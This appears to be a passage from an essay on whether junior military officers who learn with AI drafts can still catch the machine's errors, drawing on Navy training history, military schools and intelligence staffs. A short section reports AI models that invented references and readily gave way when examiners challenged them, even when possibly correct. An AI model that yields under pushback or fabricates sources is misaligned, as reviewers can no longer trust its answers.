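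The McCain's crew also misunderstood its steering system. While changing the settings, they unknowingly transferred steering control away from the sailor at the helm. Three of the key people on watch had come from another ship and had no training in how the McCain's equipment differed. The closest parallel in the Navy case to the worry about AI drafts is that the chief petty officer responsible for teaching the crew to use the system had himself received less than an hour of instruction, according to ProPublica.

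Senior officers later disagreed about which cause mattered most. In Navy Times' *How far has the US Navy come since the McCain, Fitzgerald collisions* (2022), Vice Admiral Roy Kitchener, then commander of the Navy's surface forces, listed underinvestment in training as one of four main problems and mentioned the discs. Rear Admiral Brian Fort, who led the Fitzgerald investigation, mainly blamed culture. He pointed out that the ship had narrowly avoided a collision five weeks earlier and that the crew never properly examined what had gone wrong.

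The discs may well have contributed, but the collisions don't show how much, and they came too early to show what happens when officers trained this way take command. Senior Navy officials told GAO that a change in early training could take 16 years or more to visibly affect captains, so an officer who received the discs in 2003 would have reached command in about 2019. In 2017 the captains had probably learned in classrooms, while officers who had learned from the discs held the jobs between ensign and captain, which include supervising ensigns.

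### Testing qualified officers

After the collisions, the Navy tested 164 junior officers in bridge simulators between January and March 2018 to measure how well they could handle a ship. It chose them at random from officers on their first assignment who had qualified as officer of the deck, according to Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018). Three inspectors from outside the officer's chain of command judged each test.

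| Result | Officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No concerns | 27 | 16% |
| Some concerns | 108 | 66% |
| Significant concerns | 29 | 18% |

School officials told GAO that the 29 officers in the bottom row probably should not have been qualified, because they had broken fundamental rules of ship driving, among other problems. Many of the 164 officers couldn't show critical thinking and decision-making in dangerous situations, according to Stars and Stripes' *Glaring deficiencies and decision paralysis*. The airline pilots who flew without their navigation computer had a similar weakness.

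The officers had joined after classroom teaching returned, so the discs don't directly explain these results. The new course may have been too short, or the ensigns may have learned badly at sea because the officers supervising them had learned from discs. The results could also be normal for beginners. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the Navy emphasised it had deliberately tested its most junior qualified officers. Officers before 2003 had not taken the same test, so we can't tell whether the officers of 2018 were worse.

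The test results also cast doubt on the captains' judgment, because each officer of the deck needs a captain's approval to qualify. Captains approved at least 29 people they probably shouldn't have. Most of these captains had probably entered the Navy early enough to take the old course, so good early training evidently didn't make them reliable judges of other people's work. GAO suggests this happened partly because captains had no common standard to apply and junior officers on ships under repair had little chance to drive. In one group discussion, officers said they had qualified without ever standing watch at sea. Similarly, a colonel who spent years writing summaries may still approve a bad one if nobody has said what a reviewer must check and there is no time to check it.

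Three later results help to show whether experience closes a gap in early training, and they point in different directions.

In 2019 the Navy gave the test to 38 officers who had finished their first assignment at sea. They did no better than the recently qualified officers tested in 2018, although they had probably spent longer on the bridge. The two groups were different people, and 38 is a small sample, but the result gives no sign that more time at sea was enough to improve performance.

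The second result suggests that concentrated practice can work much faster than ordinary experience. The Navy tested 18 students from the trial run of a new four-week ship-driving course taught largely in simulators. Some had never served at sea, yet in some cases they outperformed qualified officers who had done so for more than a year. An intelligence school might get a similar result by having lieutenants spend a month writing and correcting thirty summaries about invented enemies whose true plans the instructors know.

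The third result concerns more senior officers. Department heads, who run a ship's main departments, must pass a ship-handling test before they can go on to command. In 2018 the Navy limited them to three attempts, and it disqualified only 5 of the 256 it assessed that year. Given the usual length of a naval career, many of the 256 had probably joined while the Navy was using the discs. This is some evidence against the third claim, since about 98% of them could pass the test roughly a decade later. But three attempts make the test fairly forgiving, and passing it doesn't mean that they handled ships as well as earlier generations did.

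If they did catch up, later schooling probably helped. The Navy cut its first course in 2003 but kept the long course for future department heads, which has lasted about six months since the 1960s and includes ship handling. An army that lets its lieutenants draft with AI could likewise fill many of the gaps when they return to school as captains, if the course there makes them work without AI.

### What the Navy restored

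Before the collisions, junior officers had to complete 174 hours of ship-driving training in their first few years, and the Navy later planned to increase this to 535 hours by 2021. The new courses and simulator centres were to cost about $467 million through 2025. If the discs saved $50 million in each of the seven or eight years the Navy used them, they saved $350–400 million in total. The comparison isn't a fair one, because the new training is much more extensive than the course the Navy gave up in 2003. But it does show how a saving can look large when the Navy counts it every year and the cost appears much later in a different budget.

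The Navy also began to test its officers throughout their careers, much as airlines test their pilots. By March 2022 it had ten assessments in place, which officials said covered more than 1,500 officers a year. At GAO's suggestion, the Navy scheduled assessments before training courses rather than after, so that the results reflect what officers have retained from earlier training and learned at sea. Staff colleges could likewise test captains on their first day to see how years of AI drafting had affected their skills.

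Officers now keep a logbook of their time on the bridge, and by 2024 the Navy had compared the logbooks of more than 1,400 officers with their assessment results. It has used this information to help decide how many hours of bridge watch an officer needs to qualify. Nobody has comparable information for staff work. An intelligence section could start collecting it by recording how many summaries each lieutenant has written unaided and comparing that with how many planted fabrications the lieutenant catches.

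Fort also wants the Navy to stop using multiple-choice questions to test officers on the rules for preventing collisions, and to require written answers about difficult situations instead. Fort argues that poor knowledge of the rules contributed to the Fitzgerald collision and to an earlier one in 2012. The proposal assumes that recognising a correct answer takes less understanding than producing one, which is also the usual argument for making lieutenants write. Fort is offering an experienced officer's opinion, and the Navy hasn't tested the proposal.

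### Skills that can be let go

People abandon skills that machines make unnecessary. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of handwriting, which typing has largely replaced, and changing gears by hand. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning something more useful. An army that made every lieutenant draw map overlays in pencil would have less time to teach them about the enemy. Some of the work that AI has taken over from junior staff probably relied on obsolete skills too, and being unable to do that work is not evidence of how well they can review drafts.

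In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen, one of the researchers on the accounting study, argues that losing a skill becomes a problem when people remain accountable for work they don't understand. By this standard, anyone who signs an AI draft should understand it, but it's unclear which skills that understanding requires. A captain, for example, is accountable for everything in an order, including its paragraph numbering, but doesn't need to be good at numbering paragraphs.

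Celestial navigation suggests a more precise test, which is whether people need a skill to notice that the machine is wrong or only to replace the machine. Celestial navigation means working out a ship's position from the height of the sun or stars above the horizon. The US Navy stopped teaching it, then restored it in 2011 in a new course for ships' navigators, introduced after the USS Port Royal ran aground off Hawaii. According to the Navy's 2017 review, warships must be able to navigate without electronic equipment when necessary.

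If a satellite receiver goes blank, everyone on the bridge can see that it has failed. The ship then needs only one or two people trained to find its position another way, and in the open ocean they usually have time to do it. For this kind of failure, celestial navigation is needed only to replace the receiver, so the Navy could reasonably teach it to navigators without requiring every ensign to master it.

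An enemy might instead send the receiver false signals, so that it shows a believable position 10 miles from the true one. The screen would look normal, but a crew trained in celestial navigation could detect the error with a star sight. Close to shore, the crew could detect it more easily by comparing the receiver's position with radar or a lighthouse. Whether people can safely give up a skill therefore depends on what other checks they have, as well as on the machine.

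The 2011 course also taught navigators to plot a ship's course on paper charts, and the Navy described this as the foundation for understanding electronic navigation. Few navigators will need a paper chart to cross an ocean, but they learn to use one because someone who has plotted positions by hand should find it easier to see when an electronic position makes no sense. The six pilots made the same argument for learning flight planning by hand. However, the Navy's history doesn't show that practice by hand works better than other ways of teaching the same understanding.

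Much of the routine staff work passes the test for letting go. If the AI tool stops working, everybody knows at once, and the staff can still format an order correctly from an old template, though slowly. A few people who remember how can teach the rest. The accountants managed something harder, although it took them about two years.

A reviewer may need to know how the 41st Rocket Battalion usually behaves to notice a fabricated claim about it. Without that knowledge, the claim can look normal, so nobody thinks to ask a specialist who would recognise the error. Each draft therefore needs at least one reviewer with this knowledge, unless another check would catch the same error.

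Writing a summary uses both kinds of skill. Putting sentences in order is mostly a replacement skill, and a lieutenant could probably give it up without becoming a worse reviewer. Reading the raw reports and deciding what they mean builds the knowledge needed to notice errors, so if AI writes the summaries, the staff needs another way to make sure that lieutenants read the reports.

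## What instructors and students at military schools report

Officers and sergeants return to school several times in their careers, from their first courses to the war colleges that prepare senior officers for the top staffs. These schools, together called professional military education, are the obvious place to repair a gap left by years of AI drafting, as the Navy's long course for department heads may have done. Their instructors read a great deal of student writing, so they were among the first to see what officers hand in when a language model can write it.

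Since 2025, several instructors have argued in print about how students should use AI. Much of this writing is opinion, but some is first-hand observation, and a few schools have started to measure results.

### Adults who already know how to write

James Lacey, who teaches at Marine Corps University, wants schools to use AI in everything they do. His main argument in *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) is that war college students, who are close to 40 or older, learned to read and write long before chatbots existed. He thinks they probably all know that AI makes things up, and he sees no point in teaching them to work without it because they have done that for almost their whole careers. They will also go back to staffs that use AI, so he thinks schools have a duty to make them good at using it.

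Lacey gave his students about four hours of instruction in AI tools at the start of the academic year and later asked how they were using them. Almost all had AI summarise the assigned reading before class. Some had it look for weaknesses in their understanding of a discussion. Others used it during class to check Lacey's claims about cause and effect, which annoyed him but made him prepare better. They told him that AI gave them more time to think and took their analysis further, and one called it a "strategic amplifier and cognitive multiplier".

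These replies are useful evidence of what students do with AI, but poor evidence of what they learn from it. The students were writing to a teacher who had made his enthusiasm clear, and people in several of the experiments described earlier misjudged their own learning. One student said AI helped with less familiar subjects, but those are also the subjects in which a student is least likely to notice a fabrication.

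Lacey would go much further and have AI systems teach the basics for two hours a day, with students moving on from material only after showing that they understood it. He cites the Harvard tutoring trial, which tested students too soon to establish lasting learning, and the high test scores of the Alpha School in Texas. That school teaches children, many from wealthy homes, and Lacey himself insists that military education is not grade school, so it is an odd model for his plan.

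The rest of his plan is more promising for future reviewers. Students would spend the remainder of each day on wargames, planning exercises and military history. An officer who commits to a plan in a wargame and watches it fail gets the kind of feedback Bainbridge thought people need, and much more of it than in a seminar.

### Knowledge before AI

Matthew Woessner, a dean at the National Defense University, agrees that students will use AI and must learn to use it well. But in *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom* (2025), he argues that he and Lacey get so much out of it only because they bring decades of knowledge to it. He concludes that students should have to show that they can read, write, research and reason without it. When he taught statistics, he had students calculate regressions with a simple calculator so that they would understand what the software was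 doing.

While at the Army War College, Woessner observed that students readily questioned their classmates but deferred to AI on controversial issues. The AI rarely gave them a definite answer, but the way it framed a debate steered them towards one. These students were at the same stage of their careers as Lacey's. If Woessner interpreted their behavior correctly, long experience and a general awareness that AI makes mistakes did not stop them from deferring to it.

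This is one teacher's impression, though, and classmates may be the wrong comparison. The same officers might have deferred just as much to a textbook or a visiting professor. In one of the medical experiments, wrong advice misled physicians about as much whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

Woessner also wants instructors to treat AI's answers as they would a person's. Whenever a student brings one into a discussion, the class should ask what it left out, what it assumed, and whether another AI system describes the matter differently. This drill is easy to run, and asking what is missing could help students catch errors of omission. It may not be enough by itself, since flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their course on language models.

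Captain Benjamin Armstrong of the US Navy argues in *The Risks of Developing an Artificial Naval Mind* (2026) that AI could weaken reviewers by making them learn passively. He draws on research in which students learn most when they generate and connect ideas, and least when they take material in passively. He argues that students who learn with AI therefore retain less knowledge of their field and get worse at recognising false or superficial information.

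Armstrong supports this with *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the small experiment on essay writers. Minutes after finishing, only 16% of those who used a language model could quote anything from their essay, compared with 88% of those who wrote without any tools. The low figure is unsurprising, because people struggle to quote sentences they did not write. The result fits the first half of Armstrong's argument, that AI users retain less. It doesn't test the second half, because nobody asked the writers to find false statements.

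Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, make a related prediction using the medical terms never-skilling, mis-skilling and deskilling. They expect people who leave analysis and planning to AI to get less experience with ambiguous problems and so develop poorer judgement. They still recommend using AI in the classroom in ways that keep students thinking, so their position is more moderate than their warnings might suggest. Their evidence about lost skills comes from medicine and civilian education, so it adds no independent support from officers.

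### Papers with false citations

A student who hands in an AI-written essay is the only person who reviews it before the instructor does. In *Change or Just Cheating?*, Tim Devine, who teaches Army officers, and Todd Graham, a recent graduate of an Army course, report that officers increasingly use AI for essays and even theses, despite rules against it (Devine and Graham, 2026). The arguments look sound at first, but a closer reading turns up bizarre reasoning, incorrect citations and factual errors. Several students admitted having AI write their papers or exam answers, in part or in full. Some said they had spent more time fooling AI detectors than composing their own thoughts.

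Some serving officers put their names to AI drafts that contain errors, but it is less clear why. They may have lacked the knowledge to notice the errors, or they may not have read the paper properly because they were using AI to save effort. Carelessness seems the more likely explanation for the false citations, because anyone can look up a citation. Officers might take more care over a summary that a commander will act on than over a paper.

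Devine and Graham cite a 2015 study by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, which argued that Army officers face so many demands, and have to vouch for compliance so often, that they have become desensitised to giving their word. Devine and Graham think this explains why signing a pledge about AI use changes little. If they are right, a reviewer's signature on an AI draft may not mean much either.

They also acknowledge that the evidence is limited, because AI cheating is hard to prove. Instructors mostly notice the bad papers. A student who found and fixed every fabrication would hand in a paper nobody suspected, so we can't tell from these reports what proportion of officers review AI drafts well.

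Jesus Gonzalez, a retired sergeant major, has taught since 2014 at the academy that prepares the Army's most senior sergeants. In Small Wars Journal's *Observations From Behind the Desk of An Instructor* (2026), he describes a widening gap between students who can use AI and those who can't or won't. Students who can use it can produce a polished 2,000-word paper in minutes, while their classmates need days. Grades on such papers therefore depend partly on skill with AI, and a capable writer who works without it may look like the weaker student.

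Gonzalez and his colleagues also noticed that students' polished writing did not always match how they spoke or wrote informally. Some courses responded with more oral boards, presentations and graded discussions. Comparing a student's essay with their conversation is a rough test of what they can do without AI, although some people have always written better than they talk. Gonzalez has the advantage of having taught for years before ChatGPT, but he describes his account as a practitioner's observations, not a formal study.

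### Checkpoints without AI

Woessner's main proposal is AI-free checkpoints, which are assessments held throughout the year without access to technology. They could be handwritten exams, multiple-choice tests or class discussions. He expects them to motivate students as well as test them, because students who know they will have to explain the material unaided have a reason to learn it.

His model is the Army War College's oral examination, which the college introduced in the 2013 academic year. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes the format. Students know the 12 possible opening questions in advance, and examiners who have not taught the student choose three. For each one, the student speaks for about five minutes without books and then answers follow-up questions for about ten. Most students pass, but Woessner has seen some fail, and a second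 failure leads to an academic review board.

The follow-up questions are the most important part, because a student could memorise AI-written answers to all 12 opening questions. According to Woessner, one of Lacey's students at Marine Corps University had AI predict the questions Lacey would ask in the oral exam. A student can prepare for predicted questions without understanding much, but ten minutes of questions that each depend on the previous answer are harder to prepare for.

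In early 2026, Boyce and colleagues gave the same exam to four AI models, which answered aloud. All four passed on their combined grades, which ranged from B to A. However, ChatGPT got a B-minus in at least one of the three categories, and a human student has to earn a B in all three. The exam is still useful for students, who can't bring a chatbot into the room. But the results help explain why schools have lost confidence in take-home essays, since an AI can now discuss strategy about as well as many graduates of the college.

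An oral exam of this kind tests whether students can recall ideas, connect them and defend an argument. A student could do all of that and still approve a summary without opening the reports behind it. The War College could adapt the exam fairly easily by handing each student a one-page AI draft with two or three planted errors and asking what is wrong with it. The college also has about ten years of results from students who had no chatbots. Comparing those with recent results would give a rough idea of whether students now know less, although the questions and examiners have changed.

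### Experts who question the machine

ChatGPT described an outdated system for deciding what equipment the forces need as if it were still in use, and it invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini confused two of the military's main concepts for fighting wars. The examiners noticed these mistakes in live conversation, so they must have relied largely on what they already knew, which supports the view that knowledge helps people catch fabrications. But the eight examiners knew they were questioning machines, so they were probably on their guard, and Boyce and colleagues don't report looking for errors that the examiners missed.

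Faculty also found that all four models tended to back down easily when challenged. Claude, for example, immediately agreed when an examiner challenged it on a planning error. A reviewer who questions the AI that wrote a draft still has to check the source, because the model may back down even when it was right.

Woessner describes discussing the atomic bombing of Japan with ChatGPT, which told him that the Geneva Convention protects civilians even when the other side ignores it. He thought this misread the treaty, and after a long argument ChatGPT conceded. He takes the exchange as a sign of how hard it will be for students to spot such mistakes. Yet he accepts that some legal scholars hold the view ChatGPT was defending, so its concession is weak evidence that it was wrong. His account also doesn't mention that the article he quotes comes from the 1949 convention on the protection of civilians,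 which was adopted four years after the bombings. Even an experienced scholar can win an argument with an AI over a debatable point and leave a simpler problem unmentioned.

The Army's Command and General Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers, is trying to give its instructors regular practice at questioning AI. They use a grading assistant called Athena, which recommends a grade that the instructor can accept or overrule. Anthony Joyce, who runs digital education at the college, argues in *AI-First Professional Military Education* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that someone who has questioned hundreds of AI grades will be better prepared to question an AI that recommends a target. A school is a good place to learn this because a bad grade does far less harm than a bad strike.

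In a blind test, Athena graded 50 exams that faculty had already graded. Its grade was within five percentage points of the instructor's on 84% of them, and the average difference was 2.6%. Joyce then had it grade each exam as a panel of 50 imaginary instructors, some strict, some lenient and some mainly interested in doctrine. He later doubled the panel to 100 by adding a second language model. If 95 of them give a paper a B and a few give it an A or a C, the instructor has a reason to look into the disagreement.

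Showing reviewers where a machine's output is uncertain is a good idea, and an intelligence section could copy it by having two different models summarise the same reports. But simulated graders that run on the same model will often share its mistakes. If the model is wrong about what a doctrine manual says, all 50 may mark a correct student down, and their agreement will look reassuring. Adding a second model should help more than adding another 50 simulated graders.

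The blind test measured how closely Athena agreed with faculty, not whether faculty can catch its errors. It doesn't establish who was right on the eight exams where the two differed by more than five points. Joyce also gives no figures for how widely the grades varied. If most of the exams earned a B, a program that gave every paper the same mid-range B could also have scored well. The college could test its instructors directly by secretly raising or lowering some of Athena's recommended grades by ten points and counting how many of those the instructors overrule. It could then compare instructors who graded for years without AI with new ones who have always had Athena, whose position is much like that of lieutenants with AI drafts.

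In November 2025, 32 officers at the same college wargamed their plans with an AI that worked out the result of each move, a group of instructors and students report in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. The officers completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams using traditional methods completed one or two in the same time. The officers with AI also identified 40% more risks and possible changes to the plan. The AI flagged a coming fuel shortage that the logistics planners had missed.

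The officers also corrected the AI. They raised the enemy's lethality when the AI underestimated missile attacks, and they checked its loss estimates against tables of hit probabilities. This is encouraging because they were new to using AI and had only two hours of training. But they were experienced officers with reference tables, and the article doesn't report how many errors they missed. It also describes the results as better learning, although it reports no later test of the officers without AI, and the practice grades in Turkey showed how misleading results obtained with AI can be.

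### Where the two sides disagree

Lacey and Woessner both think reviewers need knowledge to catch errors, though their language suggests less agreement. Lacey accepts that critical thinking requires a large body of knowledge, which people build through intense reading, study and exercises such as wargames. He uses this point against Benjamin Jensen, who wants war colleges to become centres of AI research. Lacey replies that students can't do serious research in a field until somebody has taught it to them.

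Lacey expects AI to speed up students' reading and study, while Woessner expects many students to use it to avoid both. The experiments with pupils and programmers suggest that both will happen, and Lacey's students seem to have used AI in both ways. Asking AI to attack one's argument after class is probably good practice, but asking it to summarise the reading before class is much like reading an AI draft instead of the raw reports.

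Lacey and Woessner may disagree less about testing than they seem to. Under Lacey's plan, students have to pass regular tests before moving on, but he doesn't say whether they could use AI during the tests. If they couldn't, his plan would include the AI-free checkpoints that Woessner wants.

Woessner's January 2026 reply to Lacey, *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*, addresses the objection that military education is not grade school and argues that AI must not replace students' progress in reading, writing and critical thinking. Devine and Graham quote him as adding that only human teachers can instil the scepticism that working with AI requires.

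Devine and Graham want officers to practise both with AI and without it, partly because an enemy may jam the networks that AI depends on. They think Woessner concentrates too much on verifying what students know, and they would change the assignments. Some assignments would require students to respond live to an unfolding situation, such as in a simulated briefing to a senior leader. Others would grade students on how well they work with AI. Devine and Graham would also cut the reading students do at home, since overloaded students are more likely to cheat. This may well reduce cheating, but it would be a poor rule for an intelligence section, where lieutenants learn about the enemy by reading.

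Gonzalez proposes a similar mixture, including assignments in which students evaluate and improve what an AI has written. These assignments come closest of all the suggestions to teaching review directly, particularly if the instructor knows where the errors are and afterwards tells students which ones they missed. None of the proposals settles how much officers need to be able to do unaided, or where to draw the "competence line" in the full title of Reid's *What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (2026).

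### Cadets and lieutenants

Lacey's argument about age applies only to people who learned their trade before AI. He recommends using AI throughout professional military education, including in courses for lieutenants, but his reasons don't support using it that widely. He reports that 85% of college students admit to using AI regularly. Some of those students are becoming officers now, and by the time they reach a war college at 40, they will have had AI available since the start of their careers. A war college could adopt his plan today with fairly little risk and find in fifteen years that it no longer suits its students.

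We know much less about beginners than about these older students. Martins (2026), in *Integration of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Military Training*, surveyed 103 first-year cadets at the Portuguese Military Academy in January 2026. Most found AI helpful in class, but they rated it as less useful for tasks that demanded more thought. About 27% shared Woessner's concern, seeing AI as an obstacle when they had not yet mastered the topic. Martins takes the high level of agreement that AI is useful as a warning that the other cadets may accept its output uncritically.

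That inference goes further than the survey supports, because a cadet who finds AI useful may still check everything it produces, and one who calls it an obstacle may still copy from it near a deadline. Martins recommends surveying instructors as well, to compare what cadets believe with how they perform. Instructors' impressions would help, but like those of Gonzalez and of Devine and Graham, they would leave out any fabrications that both student and instructor missed.

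Other schools have mostly asked similar questions. Rosen (2026), in *AI in Military Education*, presented a survey of habits and attitudes at the US Naval War College. The Citadel's *Faculty Survey on the Use and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked teachers at the South Carolina military college about their experiences. These surveys can help a school decide what rules it needs, but they don't measure whether anyone can find an invented report in a summary.

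The schools that train new intelligence lieutenants could measure this more easily than a war college could. Their students arrive knowing almost nothing about the enemy, so earlier experience would have little effect on the result, and instructors who invent the enemy for an exercise know which statements about it are false. The lieutenants will be signing drafts within weeks of graduating, so the school would soon learn from their units whether its test had predicted how well they catch errors on the job.

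## What headquarters staffs and intelligence services report

Headquarters staffs work to deadlines and adopt AI largely to save time, so they can't set it aside for training as easily as a school can. The people who run staffs and intelligence services have therefore written more about which work to give to AI than about what junior staff lose when they no longer do that work. They offer plans, proposals and a few incidents, but very little measurement.

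### AI coworkers at the CIA

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). These tools would help draft key judgments (the main conclusions at the head of an assessment), compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards (its rules for sound analysis), sort incoming material and flag trends. Ellis expected every analytic platform to have them within two years, as Semafor reported in *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), and officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

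Ellis said that the AI would not do analysts' thinking for them. That depends on whether the analyst or the AI makes the key judgment first. In the summary about the 41st Rocket Battalion, that judgment would be the forecast of an attack within 48 hours. An analyst who makes the forecast and has the AI word it loses little, but one who agrees to a forecast the AI proposed has skipped the part of the job that is hardest to learn.

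The CIA argues for moving fast on AI because waiting is also risky. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said in June that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists, and promised to take "smart risks" and correct course, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. William Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst at the agency, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change the intelligence services could become obsolete before they realize it. The argument has merit because an assessment that arrives after the decision is useless, however well its author understood the enemy.

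But someone has to notice the problem before anyone can correct it. Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that software that rewards speed and easy reading gradually makes deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that this rarely shows up as an immediate error. The accounting firm had the same difficulty. Its reports were correct for seven years, and there was no sign that its accountants had stopped understanding them.

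Some in the US intelligence community also worry about mentoring. Junior analysts learn judgement partly by discussing their work with senior colleagues, and those who write with AI may have fewer of these discussions. Nobody has counted them before and after AI arrived, so this remains an argument. A mentor can still ask "Which report shows this?" about an AI draft, but can't tell from it what the junior has misunderstood, as they could from a clumsy paragraph the junior wrote alone. Because the AI draft is fluent, the mentor may also see no reason to start the conversation.

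### A test question from an old manual

*Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force* (Stenson, 2026) describes how the Army's Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate, which writes manuals on how to fight, has taken up AI. All its writers get basic AI training, and each division is to have one highly skilled user. The director, Richard Creed, compares this to teaching every soldier first aid and giving each platoon a medic. Writers use digital tools to search hundreds of texts for historical examples, and language models to help them start a draft. In one case a model produced three paragraphs and the writers kept one sentence.

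In another case, someone used AI to write a question for a test on doctrine. The AI based the question on an outdated manual. The person creating the test noticed only because they were an expert on the topic.

A real source supported the question, so this was not strictly a fabrication. Opening the source exposes the invented move to Kell Farm in a minute or two, but here it would have made things worse by confirming the wrong answer. To catch the error, the reviewer needed either to know that the Army had changed its doctrine, or to know which manual the question came from and think to check it against a list of manuals currently in force.

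One anecdote can show that such errors occur in real staff work and that an expert has caught one. It can't give a rate, because the directorate knows only about the errors somebody found. No beginner reviewed the same question, so we don't know whether a beginner would have missed the error. We also don't know whether the expert had learned the topic by writing about it, teaching it or reading.

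Creed's policy is that humans will check every line a model writes, which he says works only if "your people know their business". Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the doctrine writers, advises colleagues to treat AI like a resourceful young officer who might not know everything. This advice suits a lieutenant colonel, who has supervised many young officers, better than a lieutenant, who lacks that experience and writes less well than the AI.

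### Deciding what to hand over

Samuel Canter, a Pentagon planner, has made the most detailed proposal about which staff work to automate. His *Automating the Action Officer* (2026) divides the work of an action officer, the staff member who carries a task through a headquarters, into five stages.

| Stage | Work Canter would give to AI | Work Canter would leave to people |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Starting predictable tasks, prompting executives for missing guidance | Owning the task |
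| Assignment | Sending the task to the right office | Tasks that fit no office |
| Analysis | Going deeper once the officer has framed the problem, arguing against the plan | Framing the problem |
| Deliverable | Producing and tailoring papers and talking points | Knowing what the organisation can do and afford |
| Implementation | Collecting updates into status reports | Making people care about the result |

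Canter considers assignment the safest stage to automate and analysis the riskiest. Sending tasks to the right office teaches a lieutenant nothing about the enemy, so reviewers can leave that stage to AI. Summaries are harder to classify because writing one is partly analysis and partly producing a deliverable. Canter wants officers to work out the who, what, when, where and why for themselves before they turn to AI. The logic-puzzle experiment is consistent with this advice, since people who worked alone for longer before asking for help tended to improve slightly more.

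Canter also cites research in which AI saved the most effort for employees with weaker skills and less experience. If that holds on staffs, the people with the most left to learn have the strongest reason to use AI drafts.

Reid's competence line sorts tasks into those that should move to machines, those that people and machines should do together, and those that soldiers must be able to do unaided. Commanders would decide where each task goes, then train and test their soldiers accordingly. Reid believes soldiers need enough knowledge to fight when AI systems are wrong, unavailable or insufficient.

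Planning for an AI that is wrong leads to a different list of tasks than planning for one that is unavailable, as it did for celestial navigation. A commander who plans mainly for jammed networks could end up with staff who can work without the AI but can't catch its errors. Commanders also tend to hold their posts for only a couple of years, so they benefit from the faster staff work, while their successors inherit staff who are worse at reviewing drafts.

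Some reformers want to automate the work that lieutenants learn from. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) want to start with running estimates, which each staff section continuously updates. They cite a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which AI produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% were rated viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of theirs were rated viable. Richards and Arrington note that the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and that one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

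If unaided planners do as badly as their score indicates, a staff with better drafts and weaker reviewers could send out fewer errors overall than the staff it replaced, at least on problems that someone has prepared for the AI.

Richards and Arrington hope for smaller staffs with more expertise per officer. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also favours smaller staffs and stresses that they need human experts to verify what the AI recommends. Neither proposal can work for long without a supply of experts, and many of today's experts spent years in the junior posts that a smaller staff would cut. Richards and Arrington warn that removing too many people leaves a headquarters fragile, and they want the Pentagon to test the idea on one headquarters first. The Pentagon could easily measure speed in such a pilot, but to learn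 anything about future reviewers, it would also have to test the headquarters' lieutenants without AI at the start and end.

Several writers fear a more general loss of judgement. In the Foreign Affairs essay *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examines how growing AI use affects military decision-making. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that a commander's ability to take in a whole situation at a glance develops through practice, and that working with AI erodes it. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues more narrowly that AI produces plausible plans that obscure where somebody still has to make a judgement. This applies directly to review, since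 a rough human draft often has a visible gap at that place. These are arguments from experience and theory, and they agree partly because they start from the same premise about practice.

### Planning exercises in the Marine Corps

In the 2024–2025 academic year, a small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers, had access to a language model during four of the college's five planning exercises. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a teacher and a graduate of the college, draws its lessons from student surveys and the vendor's records of use.

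Students were more likely to use the model outside their own field. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when an exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the year's largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialties, felt little need to consult the model, and often found its answers redundant when they did.

The students knew that models make things up, and they sensibly expected a model to be better at the basics of an unfamiliar field than at the finer points of their own. But the experiments with doctors suggest that people are worst at catching a machine's errors in subjects they know least about. If so, the artillery officer relied on the model most in the subjects where he was least able to correct it. Chapa and Cantu didn't count errors, so the exercises can't show whether the students missed any.

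The students also talked to one another so much that they often didn't need the model. Chapa and Cantu treat this as an obstacle and recommend set points in the planning process where teams must bring in AI output. Woessner instead wants checkpoints where students must work without it. The conversation may be worth protecting. In the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, Army research psychologist Michael Hay describes NASA experiments in which aircrews used either paper checklists or electronic ones with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic version followed them more often and talked less before deciding. A planning team that adopts Chapa and Cantu's set points could reduce this risk by discussing the problem before looking at the model's answer.

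### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare officers or analysts who had learned from AI drafts with others who had learned without them, and count the fabrications each group caught. None of the research described so far did this. Such a study may exist, possibly classified, but people who work on the subject write as though the question is open. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, note that the US Army has experimented with generative AI in planning for several years, but that its effect on human thinking remains unexplored. Hay, in the Modern War Institute article, argues that the Army can't assume civilian findings will apply to soldiers who are exhausted and in danger. He wants experiments at its combat training centres that vary fatigue, stress, pace and how the AI presents its answers.

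Time is part of the explanation. GenAI.mil opened only in December 2025, so hardly anyone has yet spent years learning from its drafts.

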